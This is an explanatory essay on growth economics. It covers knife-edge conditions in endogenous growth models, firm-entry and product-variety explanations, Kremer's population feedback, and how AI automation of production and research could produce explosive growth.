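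Growiec also proved that if a model produces unlimited growth without a singularity, some arbitrarily small addition will make it explode and another will put a ceiling on it. Suppose X starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year. Adding one millionth of X² to its yearly increase makes X infinite after about 495 years, while subtracting the same amount keeps X from ever exceeding 20,000. But after a century, the addition has raised X by only 0.03%, which is too little to detect in data on output.

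The explosion can come much sooner if the added term has a larger exponent. With a millionth of X^50 in place of X², it comes after ten years, so a small coefficient does not guarantee a small effect. Growiec considers this possibility the most worrying one for economists who want to ignore the distant future. But a forecaster would need some reason to expect an exponent of 50, and the theorem establishes only that such a term is mathematically possible. Growiec also grants that a model that fails in 555 years is probably not flawed in the way that a model that fails in five years is.

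The theorem is therefore compatible with the last 150 years of American growth, which Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021) describes as "relatively stable". The previous section showed that a φ close to 1 or a rising number of researchers can keep growth roughly steady for that long without any exact condition.

Temple (2003), in *The Long‐Run implications of Growth Theories*, argues that economists pay too much attention to long-run outcomes, and therefore to knife-edge assumptions. Temple also argues that economists should not dismiss a model merely because it has a knife-edge assumption. Assuming an exact value can make it easier to study something else, just as holding one variable fixed does in an experiment.

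The rule works well for many practical questions. Suppose technology grows by 2% a year and a government permanently raises research effort enough to initially raise that rate to 2.2%. After thirty years, technology is 6.0% higher than without the policy if φ is 0.95, 6.2% higher if φ is 1, and 6.4% higher if φ is 1.05. An economist can therefore safely assume φ = 1 when estimating the policy's effect, but not when asking whether growth eventually fades or explodes, because the assumption already determines the answer to that question.

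The theorem also does not give the probability that a parameter has its exact value, because it defines a knife-edge by whether small changes break a condition. If φ could be any number near 1, and no value was more likely than another, the chance of exactly 1 would be zero. A good reason for φ = 1 would change that. Economists accept exactly constant returns to capital and labour for such a reason, which is the argument about copying every factory.

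Exact values can also enter through the shape of an equation, without anyone having to choose a precise parameter. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) argue that the theory of innovation-based growth is more general than it looks, because the equation for ideas has to become linear only in the long run. Suppose

dX/dt = 0.01X + 0.01X^0.5

From a starting level of 1, X first grows at 2% a year. As X rises, the second term matters less, and growth settles towards 1%. If the coefficient on the first term were 0.011, growth would settle at 1.1%. Neither coefficient needs a special value, so small errors in measuring them don't rule out steady growth. But the exponent of the first term must be exactly 1. At 0.99, the growth rate eventually falls towards zero, and at 1.01 growth explodes.

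Growiec would count this as a knife-edge condition, and under the 2010 definition it is one. Whether it counts against the model depends on where the linear term comes from. Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli showed in 1990 how capital can produce a similar path. If machines can replace workers easily enough, an economy with enough machines barely needs workers. Doubling its machines then nearly doubles its output, for the same reason that copying the whole economy would double it. This reasoning applies to goods production, but it doesn't explain why research should have constant returns to ideas.

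Davidson has used Growiec's theorem to question whether steady growth should be the default forecast. The theorem does shift some of the burden of proof to anyone who expects growth to stay exactly exponential for ever, but it is a much weaker objection to a forecast of roughly 2% growth for another few decades. It also leaves open whether some process in the economy pushes research towards constant returns, as Pietro Peretto has argued the entry of new firms can do. The theorem implies that a model of such a process would contain its own exact condition, but that condition might be easier to defend than φ = 1.

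## Can market forces keep an economy at the boundary?

Jones explained the flat growth rates after 1950 by saying that ideas get harder to find. In the late 1990s several economists offered a different explanation: a larger economy develops more products, and its extra researchers spread out over them, so no product has more researchers than before. Later versions of this theory also try to explain why growth would stay steady even if φ did not take an exact value.

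### More researchers, but also more products

Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, draws on an observation by Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who in the 1930s studied the history of merchant shipping, that inventors often solve the same problem in many ways at once. One book listed 20 ways of doing the job of the linkage that guided James Watt's piston rod, and another listed 18 radically different methods of contraception. A larger market supports more of these parallel solutions. Consumers gain from the choice, but someone then has to keep improving every solution.

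In Young's model, a firm that wants to sell a product in the next period must first pay a cost that rises steeply with the improvement it aims for:

cost = constant × e^(μ × new quality / old quality)

where μ (mu) is a constant. Better quality wins customers from other products. How many it wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε (epsilon), which measures how easily one product replaces another. Making a product 1% better raises its sales by about (ε − 1)% and its cost by μ × (new quality / old quality)%. Because new firms enter until nobody makes a profit, each firm does best where the two percentages are equal, so

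new quality / old quality = (ε − 1) / μ

With ε = 5 and μ = 3.2, quality rises by 25% a period, or about 2% a year if a period lasts eleven years. This rate does not depend on the size of the population. If the population doubles, each product could at first sell twice as much, but the profits attract new firms until there are twice as many products, each with the same sales and research budget as before. Total research doubles, but quality still grows by about 2% a year. Income per person rises once, by 19%, because people value variety.

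Jones's count of researchers therefore doesn't refute this theory, though it did refute Romer's equation. But the theory does conflict with some data on individual products. Horii reports a 2020 finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Philippe Aghion and colleagues have replied that entrepreneurs may abandon a product that has become hard to improve and start a new one with more room for improvement. If so, the difficulty of improving old products doesn't show how hard progress is overall.

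Davidson, following Jones, writes models of this kind as three equations, for output, the number of products, and the technology behind each product, and finds that they still require two exact conditions. The first is again φ = 1, this time for the knowledge behind each product. In Young's cost formula, improving a product by 25% costs the same however advanced the product already is. If the cost depended instead on old quality raised to the power 0.95, quality in the example would approach a ceiling of about 87 times its starting level.

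The second condition is that the number of products must grow exactly in proportion to the population. Small deviations from this condition have much less effect than small deviations from the first. Suppose that 1% more people bring only 0.9% more products. If the population grows by 1% a year and growth is proportional to research per product, growth rises from 2% to 2.2% over a century.

Young also described the absence of a scale effect as a "knife-edge case", though not an extreme one, because the effect could be positive or negative. If a wider choice of products made customers less responsive to quality, a larger economy would grow more slowly.

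### New firms as a stabiliser

Young's model explains why a growing population need not make growth accelerate, but it assumes φ = 1 for each product. Peretto (2018), in *Robust endogenous growth*, tries to remove that assumption. In the paper's model, output rises more than proportionally with firms' accumulated knowledge, which would make growth explode in the simpler models. Growth nevertheless settles at a constant rate, from any starting point and for what Peretto calls a "thick set of parameter values".

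A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Let Z be the knowledge of a typical firm, and suppose that total sales rise in proportion to Z^1.1. Each firm has fixed costs, such as management and equipment, that rise in proportion to Z. When Z doubles, existing firms sell 2.14 times as much but their fixed costs only double. The higher profits attract new firms, which take customers from the old ones. New firms stop entering when there are 7% more firms than before, because each firm's sales have then doubled along with its costs. If improving a product by another 1% also costs twice as much as before, the reward for doing so has risen as much as the cost, so firms have the same incentive to do research as they had at the start and growth continues at the same rate.

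If the exponent were 1.2, the number of firms would have to rise by 15% instead of 7%, and the higher profits would attract enough new firms. So the exponent does not need a particular value, because the number of firms adjusts to it.

*Super-robust endogenous growth* (Massari and Peretto, 2026) extends the argument to decreasing returns. With an exponent of 0.9, doubling Z multiplies sales by only 1.87 but doubles costs. About 7% of firms close, and the survivors' sales double. Massari and Peretto also derive a test for the type of returns. After a shock, an economy with increasing returns moves back toward its normal growth rate more slowly when it is far from that rate than when it is close, while decreasing returns produce the opposite pattern. In a panel of countries since the industrial revolution, they find increasing returns.

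That estimate identifies returns only if growth follows the model's equation, since wars or the copying of foreign technology could also make recoveries uneven. But if it is right, it weakens the inference, made throughout the debate, that increasing returns to knowledge imply a coming explosion. They would not imply one as long as new firms keep diluting research.

The puzzle is why the number of firms grows at exactly the rate needed for steady exponential growth. Davidson believes that growth would fade or explode if the number of firms grew slightly faster or slower. Davidson suspected that the exact condition lay in the assumption about fixed costs. Peretto confirmed in correspondence that growth would not be exponential if these costs were proportional to Z^0.9 instead of Z, and thought the same was probably true of Z^1.1.

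In the example, an exponent of 0.9 means that fixed costs rise by a factor of 1.87 when knowledge doubles. New firms then enter until each firm's sales have risen by the same factor, but the next 1% improvement costs twice as much. Research therefore becomes less and less profitable, and growth fades. Growiec, whose theorem implies that some knife-edge condition must exist, told Davidson that this was a plausible candidate, although nobody had fully worked through the mathematics. In a 2016 version of his paper, Peretto had said that models of this kind need no knife-edge conditions, which seems too strong.

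The condition may still be reasonable. Davidson points out that with any other exponent, fixed costs might shrink to nothing or grow until they were nearly all of a firm's costs. Economists can check this in company accounts, and no one has offered a similar check for φ = 1 in research. However, a steady share of fixed costs could only show that the exponent is close to 1. Davidson remained doubtful about the model, but it was one reason for his estimate of about a 25% probability that income per person in the leading economies keeps growing at roughly 2% a year until 2100, even if population growth slows.

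Families' decisions about children could also stabilise growth. In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, a larger population speeds up technical progress, and faster progress leads parents to have fewer children and educate them more. Growth that is too fast therefore slows the population growth that drives it. Davidson accepts this as an example of steady growth without an implausible exact condition, but doubts that it describes this century, because the United Nations expects birth rates to keep falling.

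### Does the trouble come from the power law?

Peretto keeps the critics' equations and adds firms that respond to the conditions those equations describe. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) object to the equations themselves in *Endogenous Growth*. The usual idea production function sets the elasticity of substitution between researchers and knowledge at exactly 1, and economists chose it because it makes the algebra easy.

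Dalgaard and Kreiner let the elasticity take other values. With R for the number of researchers, X for knowledge, and a and b constant, an elasticity of 2 gives

growth rate of X = (√a + √(bR/X))²

Knowledge has diminishing returns here, so growth slows as X rises. But it never falls below a, even if the number of researchers stays constant. If a is 1% and growth starts at 2%, it is still 1.1% after knowledge has grown a hundredfold. An elasticity of ½ gives

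growth rate of X = 1 / (1/a + X/(bR))

If a is 4% and growth again starts at 2%, it falls to 0.04% after the same hundredfold increase, and only a growing number of researchers can sustain growth. So one small family of equations can produce both fully endogenous and semi-endogenous growth, and neither requires the elasticity to take an exact value. Dalgaard and Kreiner conclude that nobody can say which theory is more realistic. They also see little hope of ever estimating the elasticity, even with good data on all the inputs.

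This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the power law settles the matter, but the alternative is odd too. With R = 0, the first formula still gives growth of 1% a year, so existing ideas would produce new ones with nobody working on them. Dalgaard and Kreiner defend the positive limit by asking why new information should become useless for finding further ideas as ideas accumulate. But it could remain useful and still need a person to use it.

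Both formulas also assume that doubling researchers and knowledge together exactly doubles the number of new ideas. Dalgaard and Kreiner themselves note that the argument about copying factories does not apply to the production of knowledge.

### What steady GDP growth measures

Horii questions whether there is any exponential growth to explain. Statistical offices calculate output growth by comparing the amounts of many goods in two adjacent years, valued at the same prices. They then link the yearly growth rates into an index. The index does not measure a single quantity, and the goods in its first year can be entirely different from those in its last.

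Imagine an economy that always has 20 goods. Each year a new one appears and the oldest disappears, and people spend 5% of their budget on each. After its launch, every good gets cheaper by just under 2% a year, after adjusting for quality, so people buy 2% more of it each year. The statistical office will record growth of 2% a year for ever. After a thousand years its index will be about 400 million times its starting level, but people will still be consuming 20 goods, each in an amount normal for a good of its age.

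In Horii's general version, new goods have to keep appearing, goods have to get cheaper relative to newer ones as they age, and people must not spend too much on very old goods. Researchers only need to introduce the same number of new goods each year, as happens with a constant research workforce and φ = 0, the value Jones considered most natural. The result is also robust. If prices in the example fell slightly more slowly, so that people bought 1.9% more each year, growth would stay at 1.9%. For exactly constant growth, each new good's price has to follow the same path as the previous good's, but small departures change the growth rate only a little.

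Under this solution, GDP growth loses much of its meaning over long periods. Horii accepts that the measured rate may not reflect rising welfare in the long run. The solution also makes growth of 30% a year less strange than it sounds, at least arithmetically. In the 20-good economy, once goods had launched, their prices would have to fall by 23% a year, and no quantity would grow towards infinity.

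### The gains from making fewer products

Models with growing product ranges have another problem, separate from their exact conditions. If spreading research over more products keeps growth from accelerating, then concentrating it on fewer products should speed growth up. Davidson noticed that in Peretto's model, output would become infinite in finite time if a government banned new products and the economy kept investing a constant share of output in research. Entrepreneurs who start new firms would therefore greatly reduce everyone's future income.

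Philip Trammell found that the problem affects almost all models of this type. He sets out the argument in *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety* and summarizes it in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. The argument combines two of the usual assumptions in these models, that people will accept fewer kinds of goods if they get enough of the remaining ones, and that productivity in making each good grows at a constant rate when a constant number of researchers work on it.

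Suppose that growth in each product's productivity is proportional to the number of researchers per product, that it starts at 2% a year, and that ε is 5 as before. If the economy drops half its products and reassigns the researchers, output per person falls by 16% because people lose variety. But each remaining product now has twice as many researchers, so productivity grows by 4% a year. Output overtakes its old path after about nine years and then pulls further ahead every year. More drastic cuts pay off sooner:

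| Share of products kept | Immediate fall in output | Time until output overtakes its old path |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 16% | 9 years |
| One tenth | 44% | 3 years |
| One hundredth | 68% | 7 months |
| One ten-thousandth | 90% | 4 days |

In the models, the product range can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it, so an economy that narrows its range fast enough gets infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. A real economy could not do this, because researchers cannot switch fields overnight and it cannot make half a product. But Trammell argues that even with such frictions, a narrower range would bring extremely large gains, and that any country, or even a single firm or charity, could have tried to obtain them at any time.

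*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) finds that, under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the variety of goods available in early modern times would be worth as much as multiplying income by about 100. "Schumpeterian" refers to Joseph Schumpeter, who saw growth as a process in which firms compete through new products.

In Trammell's view, Peretto's 2018 model and his later one with Massari avoid the knife-edge problem, but only by worsening the problem of excess variety. In these models, new firms have to hold back increasing returns, so growth would explode if firms merely stopped introducing new products, even if they cut none of their existing ones.

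Davidson also doubts that markets fragment as much as the theory requires, since a few organisations dominate fields like search engines, chip production and pharmaceuticals. This objection is weaker if the "firms" in the model represent products, because one company can sell thousands of them. But Davidson is unsure whether the number of products has grown fast enough either.

Young's model is the exception. The research required for an improvement rises exponentially with the size of the improvement, so concentrating researchers on one product achieves little. In the earlier example, 55 times as much research per product would raise growth from 2% to about 9% a year, whereas in the models used for the table it would multiply growth by 55. Even a million times as much research would raise growth only to about 17%. Output therefore cannot become infinite in a short time, however few products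 remain.

The market's choice is still inefficient. Young found that an ideal planner would spend the same total on research but on fewer products, and so get faster growth. In the example, if the planner discounts the future by 2% a year, Young's equations imply growth of about 18% a year, with a product range millions of times smaller than the market's. If a period lasts 35 years instead of eleven and market growth is still 2%, the planner chooses growth of about 4% and a fiftieth as many products. So Young's model avoids infinite output but, for some parameter values, still implies implausible waste.

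Stronger diminishing returns to research on each product would also remove the waste. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* calls this assumption empirically questionable and adds that it nearly rules out scale effects by itself. If extra researchers can hardly speed up progress on a product, economists no longer need a growing range of products to explain why more researchers did not bring faster growth. The paper concludes that product variety is probably not the main explanation. This supports the semi-endogenous view, though Trammell's best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity.

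### Two consequences for automation

According to Trammell, people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, have almost always used semi-endogenous models to predict AI's effect on growth. In these models, enough automation makes growth explode. Trammell worries that the movement has relied on them too heavily, partly by accident, because the models' main proponent, Jones, also has a long-standing interest in AI. If the models with growing product ranges are right, there are two possibilities with opposite implications.

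The first is that progress on any one product has a speed limit. Trammell finds it plausible that no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Suppose efficiency can improve by at most 5% a year. Once robots can do all the work, including building more robots, output grows exponentially even with no further progress, and better methods let the robots multiply faster. If output initially grows by 30% a year, it can be growing by about 60% a year after 14 years and 120% a year after 28. Such growth is at most double-exponential, meaning that the growth rate grows exponentially. The growth rate has no upper limit, but output stays finite at every date, and the acceleration could take decades.

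The other possibility is that there is no such limit and the economy really has wasted most of its research on needless variety. Very fast growth would then require only researchers who can agree to concentrate on a few products. Trammell points out that automated researchers could achieve this even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago and could not copy themselves or build anything. Trammell thinks this possibility is much less plausible than a speed limit. It also requires an explanation of why AI systems would coordinate where people have not. Entrepreneurs in these models develop new products because they recover their costs through a monopoly on something new, and automating the research would not change that incentive unless whoever controlled the systems also stopped competing for monopolies.

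## Is explosive growth also a knife-edge result?

In Peretto's models, new firms keep the economy on the boundary between fading and explosive growth. If nothing does this in the real world, growth will sooner or later either fade or explode, and neither outcome requires a knife-edge condition. In the equation dX/dt = aX^φ, steady growth requires φ to be exactly 1, but growth explodes for every φ above 1 and fades for every φ below it. In the earlier example, φ was 1.1 and the singularity came in year 500. It would come in year 556 if φ were 1.09 and in year 455 if φ were 1.11, so an error of 0.01 in φ shifts the date by about fifty years but doesn't prevent the explosion.

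Solow's complaint about luck therefore doesn't apply to someone who predicts an explosion. Growiec's theorem does cover an explosion that follows one exact path, but a forecaster doesn't need to predict the exact path. The forecaster does have to defend the claim that the exponent φ is above 1. The width of the explosive range doesn't support that claim, because the range below 1 is just as wide. If good evidence put φ at 0.5, for example, it would undermine the forecast even though growth explodes at any value above 1.

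### More people, more ideas

The best-known historical argument for an exponent above the boundary concerns population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled the last million years with two assumptions. One is that food limits the number of people. Output depends on technology A, the number of people L and a fixed amount of land T:

Y = A × L^(1−θ) × T^θ

where θ (theta) sets how much land matters. Better technology raises income per person for a while, but then the population grows, and more people share the same land until income is back where it started. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe this as the central hypothesis of the theory named after Thomas Malthus: before industrialisation, technical progress eventually made populations larger but not much richer. Kremer called θ = 1/3 a generous estimate,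 since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop. At that value, doubling technology supports eight times as many people.

Kremer's other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Because ideas are non-rival, everyone can use what the extra inventors find. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate of technology is then proportional to population. Population grows 1/θ times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is proportional to population too:

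dL/dt = constant × L²

This is the feedback equation with an exponent of 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

The simple version sets φ = 1 for ideas, the very assumption that Jones called arbitrary, but the explosion doesn't depend on it. Kremer also used the general idea production function, in which technology grows at a rate proportional to L^λ / A^(1−φ). As long as income per person stays the same, A rises in proportion to L^θ. Substituting this gives

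growth rate of population = constant × L^(λ − θ(1−φ))

Growth accelerates whenever the exponent is above zero. With λ = 1 and θ = 1/3, the exponent is 2/3 if φ is 0, 1/3 if φ is −1, and zero if φ is −2. Any φ above −2 therefore produces explosive growth, and steady population growth would require φ to be exactly −2. Growth can accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, because each new idea allows the economy to support more people, who can then look for more ideas.

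Davidson considers it plausible that growth in this model accelerates even if φ is −2.1, a pessimistic estimate that Bloom and colleagues derived from American data. At that value, the outcome depends on θ. If θ is 1/3, the exponent is −0.03 and growth fades very slowly. If θ is 0.1, which Kremer used as an example for a version that includes capital, the exponent is 0.69 and growth accelerates. Kremer's own fit, with φ at 2/5 and λ at 6/5, is much further from the boundary between fading and accelerating growth.

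Kremer compared the simple model with estimates of world population. In a regression, annual population growth rises by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passes close to the origin, as the model implies.

| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth in the years that followed | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07% | 0.00% |
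| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line fits the data fairly well from 1500 to 1960, but there is little support for it before then. Between 4000 BC and AD 1 the population rose 24-fold, yet growth was no faster at the end than at the start. These millennia have little influence on the regression because all their growth rates are tiny, and the figures are partly guesswork. Davidson thinks the true rate may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to AD 1600. That would be consistent with Ben Garfinkel's alternative, in which growth rose slowly in a single step between 1500 and 1900, with no feedback loop operating throughout history.

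Kremer's other test compares levels of technology, rather than growth rates, in five regions that had no contact with one another from about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations. The chance of that happening at random is one in 120, but Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

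### Richer people instead of more people

In the simple model, population adjusts to technology instantly. Kremer then made the more realistic assumption that this adjustment takes time, which limits the feedback. With θ at 1/3, the population can grow three times as fast as technology without lowering income per person. If the population can never grow faster than 2% a year, it cannot keep up once technology improves by more than 0.67% a year, and income per person starts to rise permanently.

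Above some level of income, people have fewer children. Kremer mentions several possible reasons, including more education and the rising value of parents' time. Population growth then falls even though technology is still improving. In Kremer's model, accelerating growth causes this demographic transition by raising incomes, and the transition then ends the acceleration.

Extra output now makes people richer without increasing their number, so population is no longer accumulable. If population grows at a constant rate regardless of output, technology settles into steady growth for any φ below 1, as in Jones's semi-endogenous model. The boundary between steady and accelerating growth has moved from −2 to 1, although research itself works as before. Davidson concludes from comparisons like this that the demographic transition probably ended the acceleration, and that ideas getting harder to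 find was at most a secondary cause. For φ between about −2 and 0.5, the models he examined generally give accelerating growth if extra output increases population and steady growth if it does not.

That also explains why the old curve is a poor guide to the present. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model in which every input except land can accumulate to data on world output since 10,000 BC. Its median date for growth above 30% a year is 2043, but it also implies growth of about 7% in 2020, roughly twice the actual trend. When Davidson refitted the model to shorter periods, it always predicted an eventual explosion. He says this is unsurprising, because such a curve will explode if growth rises on average over the data. The prediction therefore depends on whether the process behind the data still operates, which a good fit cannot show.

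Von Foerster's 1960 population curve continued to fit the data long after its explanation stopped holding. On such a curve, each doubling takes half the time that remains until the singularity. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the implied doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the forecasts were relatively accurate until about 1993. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that they then failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that humanity probably now has too few children to replace itself, for the first time.

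Those three decades of accuracy are weaker evidence for Kremer's mechanism than they look. In the countries with the most advanced technology, the link from output to population disappeared around 1880. This change wasn't visible in world population, which kept accelerating into the 1960s because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut death rates in many places while birth rates were still high.

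### Davidson's use of the linearity critique

Solow and Jones used the linearity critique against particular models, while Davidson uses it to judge a forecast. If steady growth needs an exact value that nobody can justify, then models that assume it give us little reason, beyond the historical record, to expect 2% growth to continue.

Davidson is about 75% confident in the semi-endogenous explanation of recent growth, in which income per person has grown exponentially because the population has. The United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, so on this explanation income growth will slow too. Davidson is also more willing to see the steady growth of the last 150 years as temporary, because economists have had trouble explaining how steady growth could be permanent. This period could be a transition from past acceleration to future stagnation, or a pause in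 the acceleration, which widens the range of plausible futures in both directions. Davidson says the knife-edge critique is not a core part of the case for explosive growth, which depends mainly on AI replacing human workers.

A model's fragility does not obviously make the growth it describes fragile. Steady growth did happen, and it might have a cause that economists haven't found. Davidson gives the example of a thermostat, dY/dt = k − Y, where the temperature Y always moves towards the setting k. Under Growiec's theorem, even this equation is a knife-edge case, because an added term can spoil the result, but that is no reason to expect the temperature of a real heated room to become unstable.

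Moving φ slightly off the knife-edge also changes growth very little over 150 years, as the earlier figures for φ at 0.95 and 1.05 show. For growth to die out or reach 30% a year by 2100, φ would have to be much further from 1, or research resources would have to change a great deal.

Davidson's argument for slower growth does identify such a change, in population. But the argument depends on the semi-endogenous explanation, which also requires a coincidence. Davidson cites an estimate by John Fernald and Charles Jones that the rising share of workers in research accounts for 58% of American growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Neither can rise forever, so nearly four-fifths of the growth came from temporary sources, which happened to add up to a roughly constant rate while population growth slowed. Davidson regards the steady income growth of those years as only weak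 evidence against the semi-endogenous view, since delays between research and its results and several other changes could have hidden a slowdown.

He also points out that in semi-endogenous models φ could drift anywhere between −3 and 1 without growth stopping or exploding. That is an advantage over Romer's model, but it doesn't explain why growth was so steady. With λ = 1 and the population growing by 1% a year, long-run growth is 2% if φ is 0.5 and only 0.25% if φ is −3.

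The argument for faster growth is weaker without AI. Growth has risen enormously in the past, and Davidson thinks that if we don't understand why, we shouldn't rule out another rise. This is reasonable, but it is an argument from ignorance and would hold even if economists had never noticed a knife-edge. By itself, the linearity critique is a poor reason to expect explosive growth, though it is a decent reason to doubt that 2% growth will last indefinitely.

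### Does infinite output refute the model?

Another objection, which applies to the whole explosive range, is that nothing real becomes infinite, so a model in which output does must be wrong. In the version Davidson quotes from Solow, a quantity may well pass every limit eventually, but claiming that it will pass "any stated bound before Christmas" is quite different.

Exponential growth has the same defect on a longer timescale. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would be about 10^86 times as large as today. Economists tolerate this because they use the model for decades or centuries, and Davidson defends explosive models in the same way. Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light but works well for slower objects, and the feedback from output to technology and back to output might likewise hold for a long time before physical limits stop it. Davidson adds that in some models growth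 accelerates without limit while output stays finite at every date.

Von Foerster seems to have held a similar view of his own equation. Rocha, who discussed the 1960 paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat". The exact day was a joke. Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

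A small calculation shows how much this defence achieves. If we take the path with φ at 1.1 and growth starting at 2%, and subtract one millionth of X² from each year's increase, the singularity disappears and X never exceeds about 60,000. Growth still accelerates until X is about 4,650, so the acceleration did not depend on X becoming infinite. But growth peaks at 4.2% a year. For it to reach 30%, the subtracted term would have to be about 50 million times smaller.

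The objection therefore fails against the claim that growth will accelerate, but a forecaster who expects 30% growth still has to show that the feedback would last long enough to reach that rate. World population is a discouraging precedent, because its growth peaked at about 2% a year and then slowed as families got richer and chose to have fewer children, long before the planet ran out of room. Feedback through machines would not end this way, since firms that profit from building more machines have no reason to build fewer as they get richer.

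## When machines replace workers and researchers, what produces the explosion?

Kremer's feedback loop ran from output to people to ideas, and it broke when richer families chose to have fewer children. Machines that can do people's work would restore it, because firms can turn output into more machines. Economists modelled this first for production and then for research. Replacing production workers can make growth fast, but growth accelerates only if technology improves too.

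### Copying every machine

Suppose machines can do every job in production, including building and repairing other machines, and technology never improves. The machines are then the workforce too, so copying all of them doubles output:

Y = constant × K

This is the AK model that Solow rejected, but here there is a reason for the exponent of 1 on capital. The reason is imperfect because the second set of machines also needs land and minerals.

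Growth in this economy is steady:

growth rate = share of output invested × (output / capital) − depreciation

If people invest 25% of output, a year's output is worth a third of the capital stock, and 5% of capital wears out each year, then the economy grows by 3.3% a year. The world economy grows at roughly that rate now, with people doing most of the work. For growth of 30% with the same saving and depreciation, the machines would have to produce 1.4 times their value every year. Trammell and Korinek describe this ratio of output to capital as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

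Erdil and Besiroglu made a rough estimate of it in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They assumed that an AI system needs as much computation as a human brain to do a worker's job, about 10^15 operations a second on one estimate. At 2023 hardware prices, that made an AI worker cost about $15,000. Combining this with figures for American output, employment and capital, they got

growth rate ≈ 1,262 × share of output invested / (cost of an AI worker in dollars)^0.7

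before depreciation. At $15,000, the economy produces about 1.5 times the value of its machines each year, counting the AI workers as machines. With 25% saving and 5% depreciation, it grows by about 33% a year without any technical progress.

The growth rate is very sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, which is also within the range of published estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is 2.5%. The $15,000 figure also excludes robots. An industrial robot for spot welding cost about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 4%.

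The hardware estimate assumes that chips last three years, but the growth formula ignores depreciation. If a third of the AI workers and a twentieth of other capital wore out each year, people would have to invest about 36% of output to get 30% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that some East Asian countries have saved more than that. They also expected hardware prices to keep halving about every two and a half years, which would bring an AI worker down to a sixteenth of its current cost after a decade. They did not strongly endorse the calculation, but it suggests that 30% growth with fixed technology is possible, depending on a cost that nobody knows well.

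### Better machines that build machines faster

If technology improves, each machine can build more machines in a year, and growth accelerates. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) gives this as its simplest example of a growth explosion. If the output of each machine starts to rise by 2% a year in the economy with 3.3% growth, annual output growth is 5.3% in the first year and reaches 30% after about 69 years. This is a Type I explosion, with no singularity.

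A small role for land is enough to prevent the explosion. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5% of the economy's income. If land has an exponent of 0.05 in the production function, doubling the machines multiplies output by 1.93 instead of 2. Growth then eventually stops if technology is fixed, or settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress if that rate is constant. Technical progress of 1% a year would therefore give growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in an economy where capital's exponent is a third and the workforce is constant.

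Trammell and Korinek call the loss of acceleration a technicality because growth becomes so fast anyway. That is fair for the long run, but growth can take a long time to become that fast. With the saving, depreciation and starting output–capital ratio used above, output would be growing by only about 11% a year after a century.

So far technology has improved at a rate that the modeller chose. If machines also do research, a richer economy improves its technology faster.

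### The condition for a singularity

Aghion and colleagues' third example lets machines do only some of the work in each activity:

Y = A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α)

new ideas per year = K^m × S^λ × A^φ

Here α is the share of production tasks that machines do, m is the share of research tasks they do, and S is human research effort, which stays constant, as does the workforce L. The exponent σ (sigma) sets how strongly technology raises output. With φ below 1, output becomes infinite in finite time if

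σm / ((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1

The left-hand side measures how much the feedback loop amplifies an improvement. Let α, m and φ all be ½ and σ be 1. A 1% improvement in technology directly raises output by 1%, which leads to 1% more capital. That capital raises output by another ½%, which leads to more capital, and so on, until capital is 2% higher in total. In general, capital ends up σ/(1−α)% higher. Each 1% increase in capital eventually raises technology by m/(1−φ)%, which is 1% here. The initial 1% improvement in technology therefore leads to a further 2% improvement, and the next round is larger again. If the product were below 1, each round would be smaller than the last.

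Trammell and Korinek reach the same condition in a few lines by assuming that capital stays proportional to output. Capital is then proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)), and substituting this into the research equation gives

growth rate of technology = constant × A^(σm/(1−α) − (1−φ))

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive. This is Kremer's condition with machines in place of people, and with labour (exponent 1 − α) in place of land (exponent θ) as the fixed input.

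This derivation is not quite a proof, because firms need time to build capital, so capital falls behind output when growth accelerates. Aghion and colleagues published a full proof in 2019, but Philip Trammell found a mistake and wrote a correct version. Charles Jones suspected there was a simpler proof and gave the problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. It produced the short proof that appears in Jones's *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026).

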